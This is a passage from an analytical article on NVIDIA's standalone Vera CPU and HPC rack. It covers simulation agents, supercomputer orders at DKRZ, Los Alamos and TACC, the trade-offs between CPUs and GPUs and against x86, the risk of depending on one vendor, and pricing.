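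Cutting 47 runs to ten saves far more computing time than using a CPU that is 1.9 times as fast. However, the comparison with the Bayesian method favoured the agent, because the agent's prompt contained a published paper on similar capsules and stated what yield it should be able to exceed, while the Bayesian method began with randomly chosen designs. The researchers also tried the agent only a few times. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) also predicts that such agents will need fewer simulations, but it says that URSA still needs to get better at handling errors and hallucinations.

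Agents could also replace some simulations with surrogates, models that learn to predict a simulation's result from its inputs. Grosskopf and colleagues had URSA build two surrogates from 484 earlier Helios runs, and both predicted the neutron yield well. A surrogate can make a prediction in a fraction of a second, but training these two took many times more runs than the agent needed to find a good capsule directly. A surrogate is worth building when scientists need thousands of similar predictions. They would still need the original program to produce the training data and to check designs unlike those in it. Los Alamos National Laboratory is also building ArtIMis, a larger system that combines URSA with foundation models trained on scientific data.

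GPUs threaten the HPC rack's role in agentic science more directly. The LAMMPS agent can already use them. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fusion design agents prepare simulations for the MARBL code and run on El Capitan. El Capitan gets most of its arithmetic speed from GPU hardware. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also promotes Vera Rubin's double-precision arithmetic for simulation.

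If an agent can choose between programs that do the same job, it has good reason to choose one that runs well on GPUs. Coding agents may also reduce the work of porting old programs to GPUs, which would weaken the main reason for running them on CPUs.

CPUs keep an advantage for small and irregular jobs. A run with 13,824 atoms is too small to keep a large GPU busy, while one Vera could handle several such runs at once. Simulations on GPUs may also compete with the language model for the same hardware. For the next few years, agents will probably use both kinds of processor, with CPUs running the scripts, the small simulations and the large codes that nobody has ported to GPUs.

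## Which research centres are buying Vera, and what the alternatives are

As of early December 2026, no buyer of the HPC rack appears to be publicly known. Several research centres have ordered the Vera processor, but in cabinets of other designs. When NVIDIA announced the rack, the only customer it named was the German climate computing centre DKRZ, which is buying its machine from a company that does not sell the rack.

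### HLRE-5 in Hamburg

DKRZ runs supercomputers for Earth system research. In October 2026 it ordered its next one, HLRE-5, from the French manufacturer Bull, according to the press release *BULL liefert neues HPC-System für die Klimaforschung am DKRZ* (2026). ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026) puts the contract at €40 million, including five years of maintenance. The Helmholtz Association, the Max Planck Society and the city of Hamburg are paying for it. DKRZ plans to start the machine in 2028 and wants it to run two global climate simulations at once, each at 5 km resolution.

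HLRE-5 will replace Levante, which Bull built when it was part of Atos. The German science news service idw reported Levante's value as €32.5 million. Levante is mainly a CPU machine. DKRZ's *HLRE-4 Levante* lists 2,982 CPU nodes, each with two 64-core AMD EPYC processors, and a total CPU peak of 14 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second). Another 60 nodes with four NVIDIA GPUs each add 2.8 petaflops. In 2025 DKRZ installed a second GPU section, which TOP500's *Levante GPU extension* lists at a peak of 8.34 petaflops. GPUs now provide about 44% of Levante's peak performance, up from 17%.

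ServerNews does not give the number of Veras in HLRE-5. About 1,000 would match the peak memory bandwidth of Levante's CPU section, which has 5,964 EPYCs at 205 GB/s each. Matching its peak arithmetic speed would take about 2,000. A thousand Veras would fill just over five HPC racks and draw up to 450 kilowatts, while Levante's EPYCs are rated at about 1,670 kilowatts in total.

In its 2025 tender, *Beschaffung eines Hochleistungsrechners (HLRE-5)*, DKRZ judged performance on typical climate-modelling programs rather than peak speed. It asked bidders to exceed Levante's 17 petaflops only if possible. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 30%. Winning under these criteria is better evidence of a system's merit than a quotation in a press release. But DKRZ scored complete systems, including GPUs, storage and support, so the result doesn't show how much Vera contributed.

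NVIDIA confirms that DKRZ chose Vera, but the choice of GPU is less certain. ServerNews, citing the trade publication HPCwire, reports that it will be the GB200, which combines Grace CPUs with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The tender specified only that the machine should have both CPUs and GPUs. Blackwell will be an old design by 2028, since NVIDIA has already launched its successor, Rubin, though a fixed budget could explain the choice. If ServerNews is right, the CPU and GPU sections will both have Arm CPUs, and users will have to recompile everything they now run on DKRZ's EPYC CPUs. DKRZ has some experience with recompiling for Arm, because the GPUs it added in 2025 are also attached to Grace CPUs.

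HLRE-5 will use Vera without NVIDIA's rack. Bull will put the processors in its own liquid-cooled BullSequana XH3500 cabinets. Sweden has also bought this cabinet design for an AI system, according to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*. ServerNews reports that HLRE-5 will use Quantum-2 InfiniBand at up to 400 Gb/s, half the link speed of the Quantum-X800 network in NVIDIA's HPC rack. HLRE-5's results should eventually show how well Vera runs climate models on many nodes, but they will be of little use for judging NVIDIA's trays or cabinet.

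### The American orders and the Vera Rubin machines

Los Alamos National Laboratory is getting three new systems from HPE. According to NVIDIA, one of them, Mission, will have 2,300 standalone Veras (with no GPU attached) alongside nodes that pair Vera with Rubin GPUs. Mission should start in 2027 and take over classified national security simulations from Crossroads, an x86 machine. Veritas, with about 1,150 standalone Veras, will arrive with Mission and test the technology for larger systems at the laboratory. The third machine, Vision, is for fundamental science, and NVIDIA mentions no standalone Veras for it.

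Memory capacity may be one attraction for Los Alamos. NVIDIA says Vera provides six times as much memory per node as the x86 system and more than four times as much per core. A simulation that barely fits on 600 of the x86 nodes could fit on 100 Vera nodes and send far fewer messages across the network.

HPE will mount the processors on its own GX240 blades. Each HPE cabinet holds up to 640 Veras, so Mission's processors would fit in four cabinets, but they would fill twelve HPC racks.

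The largest known order is for Horizon at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Stanzione listed 4,750 two-processor nodes, or 9,500 Veras. John Cazes, TACC's director of high-performance computing, said in NVIDIA's March release that the centre had tried six of its scientific applications on Vera and seen "impressive early results", but he gave no figures. He also said the Vera nodes were for Horizon's "CPU users", so TACC evidently expects many researchers to keep running programs without GPUs.

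In the same release, NVIDIA listed the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich and the US energy department's NERSC in Berkeley as future Vera users. But NVIDIA describes their machines, LRZ's Blue Lion and NERSC's Doudna, as Vera Rubin systems, in which Vera mainly supports the GPUs, so neither is evidence of demand for a rack without GPUs. IT-Online reports that Dell is building Doudna and that LRZ plans to start Blue Lion in 2027.

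| System | Centre | Builder | Standalone Veras | Equivalent in HPC racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | TACC | Dell | 9,500 | about 50 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE | 2,300 | 12 |
| Veritas | Los Alamos | HPE | about 1,150 | 6 |
| HLRE-5 | DKRZ | Bull | number unknown | unknown |
| Blue Lion | LRZ | HPE | none announced | none |
| Doudna | NERSC | Dell | none announced | none |

All of these centres chose their machines before NVIDIA announced the HPC rack, so its absence from the table does not mean they rejected it. The table does suggest that large centres can get Vera without the rack. A centre that spends tens of millions of euros usually negotiates a complete system with a manufacturer that has its own cabinets. The rack may appeal more to universities and companies that want a few hundred processors in a standard design.

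### The case for GPUs

DKRZ itself has produced some of the best evidence against a CPU-only machine. With the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, it led a team that tuned the climate model ICON to use CPUs and GPUs together. The new version simulates the whole Earth system, including the water and carbon cycles, at a resolution of 1.25 km, and runs fast enough to simulate several decades. DKRZ reports that the new version used one third as much energy as a CPU-only simulation. The team has run it on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer.

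Whether Vera could close that gap depends on which CPU the team used for comparison, and DKRZ does not specify it. If it was a current x86 chip, and Vera had the same 2.4-fold efficiency advantage on ICON that NVIDIA claims on OpenFOAM, a CPU-only run on Vera would use 42% of the original energy, against 33% for the GPU version. If it was Grace, the processor in Alps, Vera would narrow the gap much less, because it is about twice as fast as Grace but also draws considerably more power. Newer GPUs would widen the gap again.

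Levante's 2025 extension gives another estimate. Its core count in the TOP500 list corresponds to 176 chips that each combine a Grace CPU with a GPU. The extension drew 110 kilowatts while running Linpack, or about 620 watts per chip. A Vera and its memory use up to 490 watts. Per watt, the older GPU system has about five times Vera's peak arithmetic speed but only about 2.6 times its memory bandwidth. Climate codes depend more on bandwidth, so a threefold energy saving is believable for them, but a buyer who relied on the arithmetic figures would expect too large a saving.

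Other centres have already moved most of their computing to GPUs. The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) described replacing its Hawk supercomputer with Hunter as a move away from an emphasis on CPUs to more energy-efficient GPUs. Its next system, Herder, will have 1,488 AMD GPUs and 372 CPUs, according to heise online's *HLRS Supercomputer Herder to feature CPUs and GPUs from AMD*. HLRS lists the memory bandwidth of each GPU as 19.6 terabytes per second, as much as 16 Veras. In 2025, 83 of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers used GPUs and 17 used only CPUs, according to eeNews Europe's *Vera Rubin chips displace Intel for Blue Lion supercomputer*.

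That count overstates how far science has moved to GPUs, because the ranking is based on Linpack, which favours them. A large CPU machine can drop out of the top 100 while keeping all its users.

### What still needs CPUs

DKRZ helped build the GPU version of ICON but then ordered a machine with a CPU section, most likely because its users run many different programs. Porting ICON doesn't help groups that use other ocean or ice-sheet models. DKRZ also leads natESM, a national project that helps German groups prepare their models for future supercomputers, which suggests that many of those models aren't ready.

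Even a ported model does not always suit a GPU. Climate models divide the atmosphere into vertical columns, about 326 million of them at a resolution of 1.25 km but only about 51,000 at 100 km, which researchers might use to simulate thousands of years. A GPU of the kind in Levante's extension can hold roughly 270,000 threads at a time. With one thread per column, the coarse model would fill less than a fifth of a single GPU, and adding more GPUs would hardly speed it up. Programmers can create more parallel work by splitting the columns, but many of the calculations run in order from the top of the atmosphere to the bottom.

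Preparing input data, analysing results and testing new code also take up many hours at a research centre. Much of this work runs on a few cores and would leave an expensive GPU mostly idle. This is a reason to buy some CPU nodes, though not necessarily Veras or enough nodes to fill a rack of 192.

The right mix of CPUs and GPUs therefore depends on the programs a centre runs, as shown in its job records. If two thirds of its computing hours go to programs with good GPU versions, a machine made up mostly of CPUs wastes electricity. GPUs would sit idle much of the time if that share went instead to programs that nobody has ported and nobody is paid to port.

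### The case for staying with x86

A centre that decides it needs CPUs can also buy them from AMD or Intel. Its users can then keep using their compiled programs, build scripts and any licensed software that has no Arm version. The benefit is hardest to estimate at a centre with thousands of users, because the staff often don't know which old programs people still depend on.

x86 processors also fit into the same machines. HPE (2025) offers a CPU-only blade, the GX250, with eight of AMD's coming Venice processors, and recommends it for double-precision work. The Vera blade for the same family of supercomputers takes up to 16 processors. With the largest 256-core version of Venice, the AMD blade would have 2,048 cores, 45% more than the Vera blade's 1,408. Although a single Venice has more memory bandwidth than a single Vera, the Vera blade would have about 50% more in total, 19.7 terabytes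 per second compared with 13.1. A centre that mostly runs memory-bound codes might get more work from each Vera blade, while compute-bound codes would probably run faster on Venice. The price and power use of each blade could still reverse either conclusion.

The strongest long-term argument for x86 is competition. A program compiled for x86 normally runs on both AMD and Intel processors, so a centre can invite both companies to bid for its next machine and expect little disruption whichever wins. An Arm program can run on other Arm servers too, but fewer companies sell them. The large server makers have offered few alternatives to x86. NVIDIA calls standalone Vera "the first standard CPU option beyond x86" from these companies, but HPE introduced a server with Arm chips from Ampere in 2022.

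Buyers' habits also affect the adoption of Vera. C.R. Howdyshell is the chief executive of Advizex, a company that installs NVIDIA systems for businesses. In *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026), he says most of his customers set standards and keep to them, which makes Vera "a heavier lift initially". He expects the first buyers to be companies that like to adopt technology early. His doubts deserve some weight because Advizex earns money from selling NVIDIA's products. But he was talking about businesses and a line of servers that combines Vera with GPUs. Research centres compile more of their own software, and some already run Arm machines, so their switch should be easier.

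HPE sells both Vera and x86 servers. John Carter, its vice president of mainstream compute, said in *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* (Burke, 2026) that Vera brings "massive performance gains in specific kinds of workloads". He praised NVIDIA for being specific about those workloads and not pursuing the whole market. His view fits the independent tests, in which Vera performed clearly better than its rivals on some scientific programs and clearly worse on others.

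### Depending on one supplier

Mission will get its CPUs, GPUs and network from NVIDIA, and so will HLRE-5 if the report about its GPUs is correct. heise online's *Bavaria gets supercomputer with next Nvidia generation* reports that LRZ is making a similar change, from Intel processors and Lenovo servers to an HPE machine with NVIDIA CPUs and GPUs.

Buying everything from one company gives a research centre a single supplier to go to when a program runs slowly. The fault may lie in the processor, the network adapter or the communication library, and separate suppliers can each blame the others. NVIDIA can also tune the parts to work together, as it does with SHARP, and it says customers can keep a single software stack across its platform.

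The risk is that a centre loses bargaining power. If it wants to leave NVIDIA after five years, its GPU programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, will need porting, which may take years. Ordinary CPU programs will mostly need only recompiling. MPI programs should run on another vendor's network with little change, though solvers that rely on fast allreduce operations may slow down. Because the GPU software is the main obstacle to leaving, a centre that buys only standalone Veras takes on less of this risk than one that buys Vera Rubin.

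A centre can also split its purchases between companies. ServerNews describes Bull's XH3500 as an open, modular design that can combine CPUs, GPUs and network parts from different manufacturers. DKRZ's tender provides for an extension in 2028, so the centre might be able to add another company's processors then. Roach reported that Oracle plans to attach some of the NVIDIA Rubin GPUs in its cloud to servers with two Intel Xeon 6 processors. A centre that chooses x86 can still depend on one company. Herder's CPUs and GPUs will both come from AMD, although HLRS could later switch to Intel CPUs and keep most of its programs.

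### Prices and NVIDIA's CPU revenue

The published contract values are a poor guide to the price of Vera. HLRE-5's €40 million also covers GPUs, a network, maintenance and 60 petabytes of IBM storage. Blue Lion costs €250 million, according to The Next Platform's *LRZ Adopts Nvidia Engines For €250 Million “Blue Lion” Supercomputer In 2027*, but most of its computing power will come from GPUs.

Memory prices could make the HPC rack's cost hard to predict. When HPE announced its Vera server in June 2026, Burke reported that customers faced rising memory prices and tight supplies, though NVIDIA promised that supply of Vera would not be a problem. The HPC rack has about 300 TB of memory, so every extra dollar per gigabyte adds about $300,000 to its cost.

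A research centre can at least estimate how much a more efficient rack is worth. At 110 kilowatts and an assumed €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, an HPC rack uses about €1 million of electricity in five years. If x86 servers needed 2.4 times as much energy for the same work, as in NVIDIA's OpenFOAM test, they would use about €2.3 million of electricity. The centre could pay about €1.3 million more for the Vera rack and break even, before counting the cost of moving its software. If the x86 servers needed only 1.3 times as much energy across the centre's real mix of programs, the saving would be about €0.3 million.

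Renting Vera is a cheaper way to test it than buying a rack. It is generally available without GPUs on Oracle's large cloud clusters, and NVIDIA says CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and several other cloud companies plan to offer it. A few days on one rented node would be enough for a centre to compile its main programs and compare their speed with that of its current machine. A centre that runs large simulations should also ask the seller for a test on many nodes before signing a contract.

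NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in May that the company expected $20 billion of CPU revenue in 2026, Martin reports, and in November that this could "more than double" in 2027. Martin cites a projection of $27.1 billion for Intel's 2026 data centre revenue, mostly from CPUs. If NVIDIA's CPU revenue does double, it will be higher in 2027 than Intel's projected data centre revenue for 2026.

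Science accounts for very little of NVIDIA's CPU revenue. Horizon, Mission and Veritas together have about 12,950 standalone Veras. Even at an assumed price of $20,000 each, they would bring in about $260 million, or 1.3% of one year's CPU revenue. Research centres benefit because AI companies are paying for most of the development of a processor that also suits many simulations. But if AI customers later want a chip with less memory bandwidth or weaker double-precision arithmetic, research centres will have little influence over NVIDIA's decision.
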